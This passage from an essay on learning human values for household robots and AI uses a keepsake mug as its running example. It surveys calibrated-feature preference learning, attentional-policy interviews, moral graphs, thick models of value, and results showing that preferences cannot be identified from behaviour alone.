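Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method in three simulated settings, where a robot arm carries a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness past a stove of varying heat. Each setting has three features, which for the utensil are its distance from the stove, its distance from a person and how directly it points at that person. The main baseline, JointPref, learns one shared representation from comparisons under 10, 25 or 50 different rewards, and is meant to pick up the effects of context from them. A simpler baseline, SinglePref,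 trains on just one reward. Every method received 100 preliminary queries if context affected one feature and 300 if it affected all three, then had to learn ten new rewards from ordinary comparisons.

The table shows how often the learned rewards picked the better of two states after only five such comparisons.

| Setting | Features that context affects | Calibrated features | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
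| Block | Stove distance only | 80.2% | 65.3% |
| Block | All three | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Cup | Stove distance only | 74.7% | 65.3% |
| Cup | All three | 80.7% | 71.4% |
| Utensil | Stove distance only | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| Utensil | All three | 79.3% | 75.4% |

The largest gain with five or ten comparisons was about 15 percentage points. When context affected all three features, the gains were between 4 and 10 points. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also report matching the baselines' accuracy with a tenth as many preference queries, not counting the preliminary queries. If both methods used 100 preliminary queries and then needed 10 and 100 comparisons, the totals would be 110 and 200. The overall reduction grows when the robot reuses the same calibrated features for many rewards, as intended.

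These results show that the method works well if the third view is correct, but not that the view is correct, because the simulated users' rewards were themselves weighted sums of calibrated features.

The evidence from real people is more limited. Twelve participants each answered 100 questions about the distance between a utensil and a person, and 100 about the distance from the stove. They then rated how well the learned features matched their preferences, on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rating rose from 12.3 for the uncalibrated features to 19.4 after 25 questions, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. So people can answer such questions and recognise the result as their own preference. However, the experimenters had told the participants which part of the context to think about, and the participants judged single features rather than a robot acting on a complete reward.

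The participants' preferences also differed. Half gave the same general rule, that sharper utensils should stay farther away. The rest gave more specific rules, such as a personal zone that no utensil should enter. One person wanted the arm to keep farther from a hotter stove except when the arm held a spatula. A robot could start from the common rule, but it would still have to ask each person.

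In the simulations, the networks sometimes failed to learn that a feature stops mattering altogether in some contexts, such as when the stove is off, because randomly chosen questions rarely cover such cases well. The method also needs base features that people can understand, because people have to answer questions about them. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest that language models could write such features as code. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the earlier step of finding which features are relevant.

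### The keepsake as a calibrated feature

Suppose the owner is moving house, and the robot has only enough paper to wrap one of the two white mugs. The base value of the careful handling feature is the same whichever mug the robot wraps, and the owner gives the feature a fixed weight of 2. If the feature's calibrated value is 0.9 for wrapping the keepsake and 0.1 for wrapping the spare mug, the rewards are 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The difference is 1.6, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the owner would choose the keepsake 83% of the time.

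A housemate might agree about which mug is the keepsake but care half as much about breakages. The weight is then 1, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is 69%. The robot can reuse the calibrated values and only has to learn the new weight. The questions that ask only about handling give it separate evidence about the values. Choices about wrapping would not be enough to learn both the values and the weight, since a weight of 4 with values of 0.5 and 0.1 also gives the earlier difference of 1.6.

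This is a natural way to represent a stance, because a stance changes how much several features count at once. A single bonus for the gift would make the robot keep it, but would not make the robot put it on the high shelf or refuse a better replacement.

### What the reshaping needs to know

The calibrated values of 0.9 and 0.1 are possible only if the robot can already tell the keepsake from the spare. The network that reshapes a feature receives only the base value and the state, so if these are the same for both mugs, its output is too. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' state consists of 23 numbers for the arm's position and orientation, the locations of the person, stove and laptop, and two properties such as heat and fullness. None of these numbers could show that a mug was a grandmother's gift, so history still has to be added to the state, as in the first view.

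It can, however, help show that a property is missing. Dietrich and List prove that choices fit their theory only if people who choose one option are equally willing to choose any other with the same listed properties. An owner who insists on the gift violates this condition when the list contains only shape, size, glaze and wear. The same would happen with single-feature questions. If the owner keeps saying that one mug needs more careful handling than another with an identical description, the designers should look for a missing property instead of adjusting the network.

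Another difficulty is that people may not have preferences about the separate features. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people not only which of two mushrooms they prefer but also which has the better colour or size, and which features mattered to the choice. The learner treats any feature a person leaves out as irrelevant. It then makes new training examples by swapping the values of those features between the two mushrooms and keeping the person's answer. In tests on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons. But Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

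The swapping can do harm with keepsakes. Suppose the owner keeps a white mug over a blue one and explains that the white mug was a gift from the grandmother. The explanation mentions none of the listed features, so the learner swaps all of them and adds an example in which the owner prefers a blue mug to a white one. The added example is accurate, because the owner would still keep the gift if it were blue. But the learner has no record of which mug was the gift, so it sees one example favouring white and one favouring blue, and infers that the owner is indifferent.

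One reply is to add a property for each object. Dietrich and List's theory allows properties such as "the option is x", and with enough of them it can reproduce any fixed ranking of objects. Dietrich and List concede that this explanation is unilluminating, because the only reason it gives for choosing an option is that it is that option. Like the label on the grandmother's mug, such a property also doesn't carry over to the next heirloom.

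A better reply is that preferences that seem to be for a whole object often depend on a relation that the list leaves out. The person who prefers the football may want to play football, and the mug's owner cares who gave it. Windsor's example of two interchangeable prints of a family photograph supports this reply for keepsakes, because the prints' worth seems to depend on their shared history, which is a property even though it isn't visible.

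Relations can also change whether a feature counts for or against an object. A chip in the rim makes the supermarket mug worse, but the owner may be fond of a chip that the grandmother made. A calibrated feature can represent this, since its network can give the same chip a low value on one mug and a high value on the other. But then context is not just changing how much a constant dislike of chips matters. Defenders of the third view can say that the constant preference is a more general one, perhaps for keeping what the grandmother left behind, just as the wish for safety is more general than the wish to stay away from stoves.

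But if a more general preference can always be found to explain a choice, no choice could count against the claim that preferences stay fixed. Callahan made much the same complaint about constant tastes in economics, and Dietrich and List warn that their own theory cannot be refuted if the modeller may add any property. Designers can keep the claim testable by fixing the list of features in advance. If the owner's weights are constant, the weights the robot learns from everyday crockery should also predict how the owner wants it to treat the grandmother's teapot.

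## Fourth view: what a person attends to is part of what they value

A feature can matter in a choice because of the circumstances, as on the third view, or because the person makes a practice of looking for it. On the fourth view, such a practice can be part of what the person values, so, unlike on the second view, a learner should not treat attention purely as a source of error.

### Deciding what to look for

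Economists often infer people's interests from their choices, or "revealed preferences." Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, grants that choices are good evidence because they are detailed, reflect real trade-offs, and are made even by people who can't explain their motives. But economists take the options as given, and Edelman thinks people reveal more about themselves in how they come up with the options.

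The main example is a person making a witty remark to colleagues. When they speak, they choose that remark over silence or a second-best quip. But they had earlier decided to focus their attention on finding witty things to say, and since then they have been trying out phrases in their head and looking for funny ways to see a situation. Without that decision, neither the remark nor the quip would have been an option. Edelman calls what the person adopted an attentional policy, a settled way of looking for certain things in a certain kind of situation. For example, some shoppers look for a low price and others for durability. Edelman suspects that much of what we call personality consists of such policies.

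Attention is limited, so nobody can fully follow every attentional policy at once. A speaker who is looking for witty things to say has less attention left for tact or precision, although anyone can claim to value all three. Policies are also more specific than the words people use for them. For example, one person may be honest by noticing what they feel about each topic and letting it show, while another may be honest by noticing and correcting false impressions that a listener might get.

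An interviewer can check whether someone really has a policy by asking about recent occasions when it applied. A person who makes a practice of being vulnerable with friends should remember several chances to do so, including some they passed up. They should also know when the policy doesn't apply, such as when they give directions to a stranger.

### Means to a good life and parts of one

People adopt attentional policies for different reasons. Edelman compares a driver who watches the road to avoid a crash, an employee who speaks carefully because the boss fires anyone imprecise, and a person who decides to be more honest with friends. This last person recently told a friend about a struggle. Since then the friendship has felt closer, the person has found it easier to know what to say, and the friend has been unexpectedly helpful.

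All three have noticed benefits. The driver and the employee make an instrumental judgement that the policy will bring about a result they want. The honest friend makes a constitutive judgement that honesty is part of a good friendship. The benefits are evidence for this judgement, but the judgement is about how a part belongs to a whole, not about cause and effect. Making this judgement also saves effort, because the person decides once that friendship and honesty belong together and doesn't have to weigh the pros and cons in every conversation.

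A constitutive attentional policy is one that a person adopts through a judgement of this second kind. Edelman proposes four tests for recognising such a policy, and the table shows how they apply to two of the examples.

| Test | Watching the road | Being honest with friends |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the policy wise? | A few reasons, all pointing to one result | Many loosely connected reasons, and a sense that there are more to discover |
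| Would the person keep it if it made no difference to the benefits? | No, they would be glad to attend to something else | Yes |
| Would they let a clone do it for them? | Yes | No |
| Where is their attention while they do it? | Partly on whether it is working | Wholly on the activity |

Edelman reports that the four answers almost always agree, but gives no figures. But they can differ. For example, someone who regards caring for a sick partner as part of their marriage will still keep checking whether the fever has gone down, and may be grateful for a nurse at night. The question about losing the benefits seems closest to the distinction, since it directly asks whether the person wants the policy only for its results. The other answers are better treated as indirect evidence.

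The distinction affects how a learner should interpret a choice. In another of Edelman's examples, Janet takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com. She says that it is the only way her children can eat, that she would feel crushing guilt otherwise, and that she believes in taking responsibility for her family. An interviewer would first use the tests to check that taking responsibility is a constitutive policy for her, then ask which options she considered and what she was looking for when she found them. She would have found a wider variety of options if she was looking for ways to take responsibility than if she was looking for any job that would feed her family.

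If responsibility guided the search, Edelman counts the job as a meaningful choice, which expresses Janet's values. Otherwise the choice mainly reflects a tough situation, and she would prefer a better one. Edelman wants recommender systems, welfare calculations and voting procedures to count only meaningful choices, so that companies gain nothing by leaving people without alternatives.

But a list of options may be short only because few options exist. A parent whose rent is due on Friday can care deeply about responsibility and still find just one job. Ignoring Janet's choice would also discard the information that this job feeds her children, and a recommender that stopped showing her such jobs would make her worse off. Edelman also suggests treating such a choice as a reason to ask whether the person wishes their options had been different, which avoids this problem.

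### Applying the tests to the mug

Edelman doesn't discuss keepsakes, but an invented interview shows how the tests might work for one. Suppose the mug's owner drinks tea from the gift every Sunday and makes a point of thinking about the grandmother. Asked why, the owner says it slows the morning down, gets the children to hear stories about her, and prompts a phone call to an aunt, then thinks of other reasons. The owner would still want the Sunday tea even if a photograph brought back just as many memories. The owner is happy for the robot to wash the mug but would not have a clone do the remembering. While drinking, the owner thinks about the grandmother and does not monitor whether the tea is improving their mood.

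By these tests, remembering the grandmother over tea is a constitutive policy. Watching to make sure nobody knocks the mug over is an instrumental one, because it has a single purpose and the owner would gladly leave it to the robot. A reward function that scores only the mug's survival doesn't capture this difference, so it would give the highest reward to a robot that sealed the mug in a padded box in the attic, even though that would end the Sunday tea.

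The tests also change how we interpret the choice the owner made when late for a train. The owner was looking for the nearest mug because they had a train to catch, so an instrumental policy produced the choice, and Edelman would leave it out. In all nine remaining choices, the owner picked the gift. Xing would also discount the hurried choice, but the two views differ about Sundays. In Xing's model, attention only affects how well a choice reflects a value, whereas on the fourth view the owner's attention to the grandmother is something the robot should protect.

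### From interviews to a moral graph

Edelman didn't claim that such interviews could supply data on a large scale, and conceded that they require people to be more introspective and articulate than choices do. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used a chatbot to conduct the interviews. They define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might look for places that are open and places that suit an intimate conversation. Only looking for intimacy reflects a value, because opening hours matter merely as a means.

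Their procedure has five steps.

1. A participant picks a question that someone might ask ChatGPT, and says what the answer should take into account.
2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks what the participant paid attention to in similar choices of their own, or what someone they admire would pay attention to. If the participant starts with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot can ask what good thing the rule is there to protect.
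3. The chatbot turns the answers into a values card, which has a title, a one-line summary and a list of attentional policies. The participant can ask for changes.
4. A program merges cards from different people when anyone following either card would attend to exactly the same things.
5. GPT-4 writes short stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.

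The list of policies mainly determines which value a card describes. In *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a talk about the project, Klingefjord (2024) explains that three people who all say they value honesty may end up with three different cards. One attends to whether a statement feels right in their body, another to whether listeners will take it to mean something stronger than intended, and a third to whether rigorous methods support it.

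A person considers one value "wiser" than another in a given context if, once they have learned to choose by the first, they no longer need the second there. The wiser value may clarify what was really important about the other, or balance it against something else that matters. In the trial, participants agreed that someone trying to motivate a child becomes wiser by moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity. Both aim at a sense of achievement, and curiosity serves that aim better. Participants did not rank igniting curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment, because these are different goods.

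The result is a moral graph. Its nodes are the values cards, and an arrow runs from one card to another if most of the participants who judged the pair thought the second card wiser in a given context. Klingefjord and colleagues find the wisest values for a context using PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. Suppose one participant judges A wiser than B and another judges D wiser than A. A and D have one vote each, so a simple count would leave them tied. With PageRank's usual setting, where each value passes on 85% of its score, the scores of B, A and D are in the ratio 1 to 1.85 to 2.57. D scores higher than A because its vote came from a comparison with A, which already had a vote over B.

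### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure on 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose among three questions. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do; in another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework; and in the third, someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The median participant took 15 minutes. The trial produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle.

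The interviews produced a values card for 97% of participants, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value had a fair position in the graph. In two comparison groups of 300 people, participants instead voted on one another's written statements. The interview procedure scored higher on every question about legitimacy that Klingefjord and colleagues considered relevant.

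They also tested whether values that reflect expertise rise in the graph's ranking. Among 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As they added more participants' judgements, this value rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple vote count. The result is encouraging but rests on one value that appeared in only 22% of those conversations.

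Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants a mixture of cards from all three questions and asked which would be wise to apply to the question they had chosen. Participants picked 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of those from the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that values cards generalise to new situations, but the result could also mean that the cards are too general to show what matters in a particular situation. The program had also selected cards similar to the participant's own value, which would make cards from other questions look more relevant.

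The judgements of wisdom depend on stories that GPT-4 wrote to make each change look like a plausible gain, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could measure this by showing other participants the reverse story, in which a parent moves from igniting curiosity to instilling discipline. If those participants also judged the parent wiser after the change, the arrow would reflect the storytelling.

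The trial partly answers the objection that the method works only for articulate people. With a chatbot's help, nearly everyone in a broad sample arrived at a card. But the participants were all people who take part in online studies, and some people whose values a household robot may need to learn can't explain them in a conversation. An owner with dementia, for example, might reach for the grandmother's mug every morning and be unable to say why. Edelman suggests that other data could help, such as purchases that show whether someone shops by price or by quality.

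Another objection is that people may invent their reasons after the fact, and the chatbot's help makes this objection stronger. Wu's experiment shows that people can mistake an answer they rejected for their own choice. They might also accept a values card that a chatbot wrote for them, so their satisfaction with the card would not show that it was accurate. Edelman's questions about recent occasions offer some protection, because the answers can conflict with what the person did.

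Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a further reply in a footnote. People's reasons can justify their actions even if they don't cause them, and a system that aims to act in justified ways needs to know those justifications. This reply works well for a robot deciding how to treat the mug, since the robot can rely on what the owner sincerely endorses today. It doesn't support Edelman's claim that an earlier decision about what to look for explains the choice, because that claim is about causes.

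Nobody has yet shown that values from such interviews make an AI system behave better. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for later work. In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small language model that marks parts of its answers with the attentional policy that inspired them. But its training conversations are synthetic, a chain of prompts selected the policies used in them, and the release includes no evaluation. In August 2025, the institute was looking for people to test a social app as part of its research on markets in which AI agents would negotiate for consumers. *Aligning to context*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, puts the field at about five full-time staff.

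### Preferences that people construct from values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument that preferences are not basic gives the fourth view some independent support. A preference is only a person's ranking of one option above another. To predict how the person will rank new options, a learner needs information about what produced that ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three stages.

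1. The person evaluates the options by several separate standards, such as beauty, helpfulness or health.
2. Where possible, they commensurate the results, which means weighing them against one another to reach a ranking that suits the context.
3. They decide what to do on the basis of that ranking.

When the owner packs for a house move, for example, the gift may be better as a reminder of the grandmother, and a steel flask may be better as something that won't break. How the owner ranks them depends on the context, and may change for a weekend's camping. This resembles the calibrated features of the third view, except that weighing the options may not produce a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Some people may have no ranking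 of these options, which a reward function can't represent.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks. People buying groceries usually know how to trade quality against cost, so a single score does little harm. But the researchers doubt that a score learned in one such context will still be right in another. Their model does not imply that attention is valuable in itself. A learner could represent all three stages and still treat attention as only a way to gather information for the evaluations.

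### Thick models of value

Most research on aligning AI with human values still relies on preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The sample favours this result, because every paper in it is or cites one of four influential works, which helped establish training on human preferences. But *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) also says that AI research commonly assumes preferences are concrete expressions of values.

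Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that neither preference orderings nor plain text represents values well. Klingefjord and Lowe also contributed to the paper, so it develops the earlier proposal and is not an independent assessment of it.

Their first complaint about preference orderings is that they mix values with everything else that affects a choice. Someone who puts a career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. Economists try to correct for this by excluding choices people make while addicted or misinformed. But to decide what counts as addiction or full information, they need a view about what is good for people, and the ordering doesn't contain one.

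An ordering also leaves out reasons. It can show that a person ranks health above work, but not that they want to stay healthy so they can be there for their children. Edelman and colleagues allow that a preference model could include such reasons if its states were detailed enough, but they think this would require an impractically large number of states. This objection also applies to the first view, which proposes adding a person's history to the state, but it is weaker when a short summary of that history is enough, such as a record of who gave which object.

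Preference orderings also represent shared practices poorly. People applaud in a concert hall to show appreciation, and applauding there is itself the act of showing it. A model based on individual preferences can assign reward to the listener's clapping or to some benefit it brings, but it does not represent what the clapping means.

Developers write principles for chatbots in plain text, which can state reasons and meanings, but Edelman and colleagues object that text alone doesn't settle how to apply the principles. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. If it chooses badly, its developers can't easily tell which principle it misapplied, and adding another may cause problems elsewhere.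 A written statement of a user's values can also contain slogans, or ideas that the user simply accepted from a chatbot.

Their alternative is what they call thick models of value. Philosophers call a concept thick if it describes as well as evaluates. To call someone honest is to praise them and to say something about how they behave, whereas to call them good is only to praise them. A thick model puts constraints on what can count as a value, much as a grammar constrains sentences without determining what anyone says. Edelman and colleagues describe four kinds of constraint:

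- The model can limit what values are about or what form they take, as values cards do by leaving out mere means.
- It can require a link to real practices, for instance by counting a rule as a norm only if a community accepts it.
- It can test whether a value is useful in some uncontroversial way, such as by remaining beneficial for different people and in different situations.
- It can require each new value to improve on an earlier one. Respect for one's listener, for example, may explain when honesty should come before tact and when it should not.

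A values card is text that a language model has to interpret, so some of the objections to plain text also apply to it. Its format rules out some slogans and makes two people's values easier to compare, but a chatbot could still misapply a policy such as looking for "opportunities to guide the user towards their passions". A long written document that explains the reason for each principle would also supply some of the structure that Edelman and colleagues want. In their table of the approach's drawbacks, they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". They also list as an open question whether attentional policies can reliably guide an AI agent in ways that users would endorse.

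### A policy and a particular mug

Thick models may also be too strict for keepsakes. The grandmother's mug would do badly on the test of whether a value stays beneficial across people and situations, because hardly anyone but the owner gains from keeping it. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from tastes and passing fads, but a filter that keeps only widely shared considerations would remove personal significance too. The owner could pass the test with a more general value, such as remembering the people one has loved, but a robot could not work out from that value which mug to keep.

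Attentional policies in general have the same problem, because they describe how a person attends but not what deserves the attention. After the careless guest swaps the mugs on their hooks, the owner drinks from the supermarket mug on Sunday and thinks about the grandmother just as before. The owner has followed the policy, but would be dismayed to learn of the mistake, especially if the robot had meanwhile thrown away the gift.

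The moral graph makes this harder to fix, because Klingefjord and colleagues merge cards from different people. Merging suits shared values such as honesty, and 95% of participants felt the merged card represented them well. But a card about one woman's mug would match nobody else's. In one published interview, the chatbot lost this kind of restriction. The participant opposed abortion on religious grounds, and the chatbot produced a card about helping users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant approved of the card as long as the user was a Christian, since encouraging people of other faiths would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to the participant and asked again. The participant said no, then, when asked once more, answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked the participant for submitting the value and left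 the card unchanged.

A better solution is to combine the policy with a record of the owner's history. Suppose the owner's policy is to look after gifts from loved ones who have died. The robot can then use its records to identify the grandmother's mug and teapot, and leave out the vase from the disliked uncle. Because an interviewer can ask the owner what they look for, the policy also helps the robot generalise to other heirlooms, which the robot could not do from the owner's choices between the two white mugs.

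The combination still treats the grandmother's mug and teapot alike. That is right if they have the same history, as with Windsor's two prints of a family photograph. An owner who would save the mug first may be able to say why, perhaps because it was the grandmother's last gift, and the interviewer can add this reason to the policy. On Lovett and Riedener's contact account, the mug might also matter more because more of the grandmother's affection has reached the owner through it. But some owners will insist on the mug and have no further reason to give. The robot should then save the mug first, even though no policy on the card explains why.

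## Can data separate value from attention and history?

All four views can explain why the owner keeps the grandmother's mug nine times out of ten, but they imply different things about what the robot should do next. Its designers therefore need evidence that favours one view over another, and observing more choices between the mugs would not provide it. Measuring how people choose, asking the owner questions and learning about the owner's other values all help, but each depends on assumptions that the data can't check.

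### One number, several explanations

Suppose an owner chooses the gift over its twin 73% of the time, so the log-odds are about 1. In Xing's model, the log-odds equal the default plus the attention multiplier times the difference in value, and many combinations of these three quantities give the same result.

| Difference in value | Attention multiplier | Default | What the owner might be like |
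|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Mildly prefers the gift and looks carefully |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | Treasures the gift but barely looks |
| 0 | Any | 1 | Doesn't mind which mug stays, but favours one hook from habit |
| −3 | 1 | 4 | Prefers the twin, but has a very strong habit |

Xing proves that the same problem affects any set of comparisons. Whatever values and multipliers a designer picks, some set of defaults reproduces the choices exactly. Each of these defaults equals the observed log-odds minus the multiplier times the difference in value. In the last row, this gives 1 − 1 × (−3) = 4.

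History can affect these choices by making the gift worth more to the owner because of the grandmother, or simply by leaving a habit after years of reaching for the same hook.

More choices of the same kind would only measure the log-odds more precisely. The standard error is about 0.23 after 100 choices and 0.02 after 10,000, but all four rows predict 73%, so they fit equally well at any sample size. Even when the learner knows the multiplier, low attention makes the data less informative. Suppose a learner must pick the right reward function from 1,024 candidates, and each choice provides at most 0.001 bits of information for telling any two apart. By Xing's bound, it needs at least 4,000 choices to be right half the time. At a quarter of the attention, each choice provides about a sixteenth as much information, so the minimum rises to about 64,000. The bound applies however well the learner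 selects its questions.

Assumptions can reduce the ambiguity. If every default is zero, the majority choice in each pair shows which option is better, though not by how much. If the multiplier is also the same for every pair, the log-odds show the relative sizes of the differences in value.

Varying the conditions can replace some of these assumptions. Suppose that when the owner is late for a train, the log-odds of keeping the gift are −1.4 if the twin is nearer and 2.6 if the gift is nearer. Changing which mug is nearer reverses the default but doesn't change the difference in value. The average of the two figures, 0.6, is the difference in value multiplied by attention, and the default adds or subtracts 2. If the log-odds on unhurried days are 4 whichever mug is nearer, the owner's attention on hurried days is 0.6/4, or 15%, of its usual level.

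The robot still can't tell whether the 4 reflects a difference of 4 at full attention or 8 at half attention. It also can't detect a habit of favouring one hook, because the mugs stay on their hooks. And the calculation assumes that being late changes only attention and defaults, but on the third view, saving time may really matter more that morning.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result that doesn't depend on a model of attention. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which covers everything that turns the reward into actions, including biases and lapses. The person's policy π, meaning what they would do in each situation, is then

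p(R) = π

For every policy and every reward function, some planner makes this equation true, because a planner can return that policy whatever the reward is. Predicting the owner's every action would therefore not be enough for a robot to infer what the owner wants. The result also covers rewards that depend on the past, since designers can include the whole history in the state.

When many explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Three unhelpful explanations are about as short as any that fit:

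- The owner wants nothing and acts by fixed rules.
- The owner gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always picks the best action.
- The owner gets a reward of −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always picks the worst action.

Each of these programs is only slightly longer than the policy itself, which every explanation has to reproduce. A realistic description of a person needs more detail. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a realistic planner would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann give several arguments that realistic explanations are longer, but this is still a conjecture. They do prove that, given a reasonable programming language, each realistic explanation has an opposite of about the same length.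 The opposite reverses both the reward and the planner's response to it, which leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Xing's model rules out some of these possibilities. Its multiplier can't be negative, so attention never pushes people towards the worse option, and only a large default could explain an owner who kept choosing the worse mug. Researchers still need to limit or measure the defaults and multipliers. Armstrong and Mindermann call for broader "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They note that people routinely judge what others want and when others have made mistakes, and that these judgements often agree, so people must share some assumptions of this kind.

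The robot might assume, for instance, that the owner chooses better with time to look at the hooks than when late for a train. Most people would accept this assumption, but no record of the owner's choices could establish it. Statements from the owner wouldn't be enough by themselves either, because talking is also behaviour, and the robot needs a reason to treat them as honest and well informed.

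### The mug in the owner's model of the world

A learner could make all the right assumptions and still lack the variable that matters to the person. In the post *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people value things in their own model of the world, such as trees, cars and other people, which they infer from what they see and hear. They want these things to actually be a certain way, not just seem that way. For example, someone may want a person who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even though they will never find out.

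People's choices depend on their estimates of such things, and don't show how they value things they can't affect. So many of a person's values couldn't be determined from their behaviour, even if they were perfectly rational.

Suppose the owner values the mug because their late grandmother drank from it, while the robot records which objects were gifts from someone who has died. Both descriptions fit the mug. But even with a perfect record of gifts, the robot could overlook the value of a cup that the grandmother used on every visit and never gave away, and overvalue a tea set that she gave the owner unopened.

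The owner's variable may also match nothing in the kitchen. For example, the grandmother may have broken her mug, replaced it with a new one just before the gift, and never mentioned it. If the robot finds the receipt for the new mug, it can use the owner's model, which relies on a false belief, or its own more accurate model, in which "the mug she drank from" no longer refers to anything on the shelf. Wentworth describes this dilemma using the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy.

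Language models make the ordinary cases easier, because they can usually interpret phrases like "the mug she drank from". But the robot still has to work out which object in the kitchen fits the phrase, and what the owner would want if none does. Wentworth thinks at least some human concepts match real patterns that a very different mind could recognise. For example, examining one tree helps to predict what other trees are like. Knowing who drank from a particular mug twenty years ago helps to predict very little, so a learner is less likely to form that concept unprompted.

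### Watching how people choose

Records of how someone made a choice can provide information that the choice itself doesn't. *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* (Tavares, Perona and Rangel, 2017) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people compared tilted lines with a target angle. The researchers tracked people's eyes and timed their answers. They also set the angles, so they knew the true difference between the options, which ranged from zero to three steps of 5°. Xing later analysed the results.

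The same difference affected some people's choices much more than others'. Each step raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.45 for the least sensitive person and by 2.70 for the most sensitive, a sixfold range. At a difference of one step, that means being right about 61% and 94% of the time. A learner that ignored this variation would infer that the options were six times further apart for one person than for the other. Eyesight and effort, as well as attention, could explain part of the range.

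Response times gave some information about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the lines were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing estimates that each response time carried 0.035 bits of this information, while each choice carried 0.0001 bits. At that rate, a learner would need at least 29 timed choices to answer one evenly balanced yes-or-no question about the size.

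It's less clear that response times would reveal a large difference that people can't easily see. In models of this kind of decision, people gather evidence until they have enough for one option. Evidence builds up slowly when the options are close in value or when a large difference is hard to detect. The experiment showed the whole difference on the screen, so it didn't test the second case.

Each extra second of looking at one line went with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as the average effect of a whole step, which was 1.14. Xing treats this as a default, which adds the same amount whatever the options are worth. Tavares and colleagues use a model in which looking at one option reduces the weight of the other. *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* sets out its formula. While a person looks at the left option, the evidence for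 it grows at an average rate proportional to

r_left − θ × r_right

where r_left and r_right are the values of the two options and θ is a number between 0 and 1. While the person looks right, the rate is θ × r_left − r_right.

Tavares and colleagues estimated θ, the weight given to the value of the option a person isn't looking at, at 0.36. If the left option is worth 3 and the right option 2, evidence for the left option builds at a rate of 2.28 when the person looks left and −0.92 when they look right, so shifting their gaze changes the rate by 3.2. If the options are worth 1 and 0, the change is only 0.64, although the difference in value is the same. If this model is right, a fixed correction for each second of looking would be too small for options that people value highly.

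This association alone doesn't show that looking affects choices, but a second experiment by Tavares and colleagues, with 20 people, gives better evidence. On each trial, a computer picked one of the lines at random and asked for an answer only once the person had looked at that line for at least 0.8 seconds and at the other for at least 0.2. The extra looking biased choices as their model predicts, and nobody reported noticing the rule. But the line the computer picked also appeared first, by 0.45 seconds on average, which may account for some of the effect.

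A person's gaze is harder to interpret at home. In one scene from *RobotValues* (2026), a dataset of 8,707 household dilemmas, a woman pauses over a box of personal mementos while a robot clears a storage area. She may have paused because she treasures one of them or because she is trying to remember whose it was.

### Asking the owner

Asking people is often easier than interpreting their eye movements. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a household robot see through a person's smart glasses and ask about the objects they handle. The system picks out an object and looks up household tasks in which the robot might use it. A language model then lists personal facts that could change what the robot should do. If the task is fetching water, these facts might be whose cup it is, what its owner drinks from it and whether anyone else may use it.

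The system leaves out facts it already has and scores each remaining fact from 0 to 2 for relevance to the current activity and from 0 to 2 for usefulness to the robot. It multiplies the two scores and asks about the fact with the highest product. This rule could miss keepsakes. While the owner makes tea, the language model might give a relevance score of 0 to the fact of who gave them the mug. The product would then be 0, and the robot wouldn't ask, however useful the answer would be the next time it clears a shelf.

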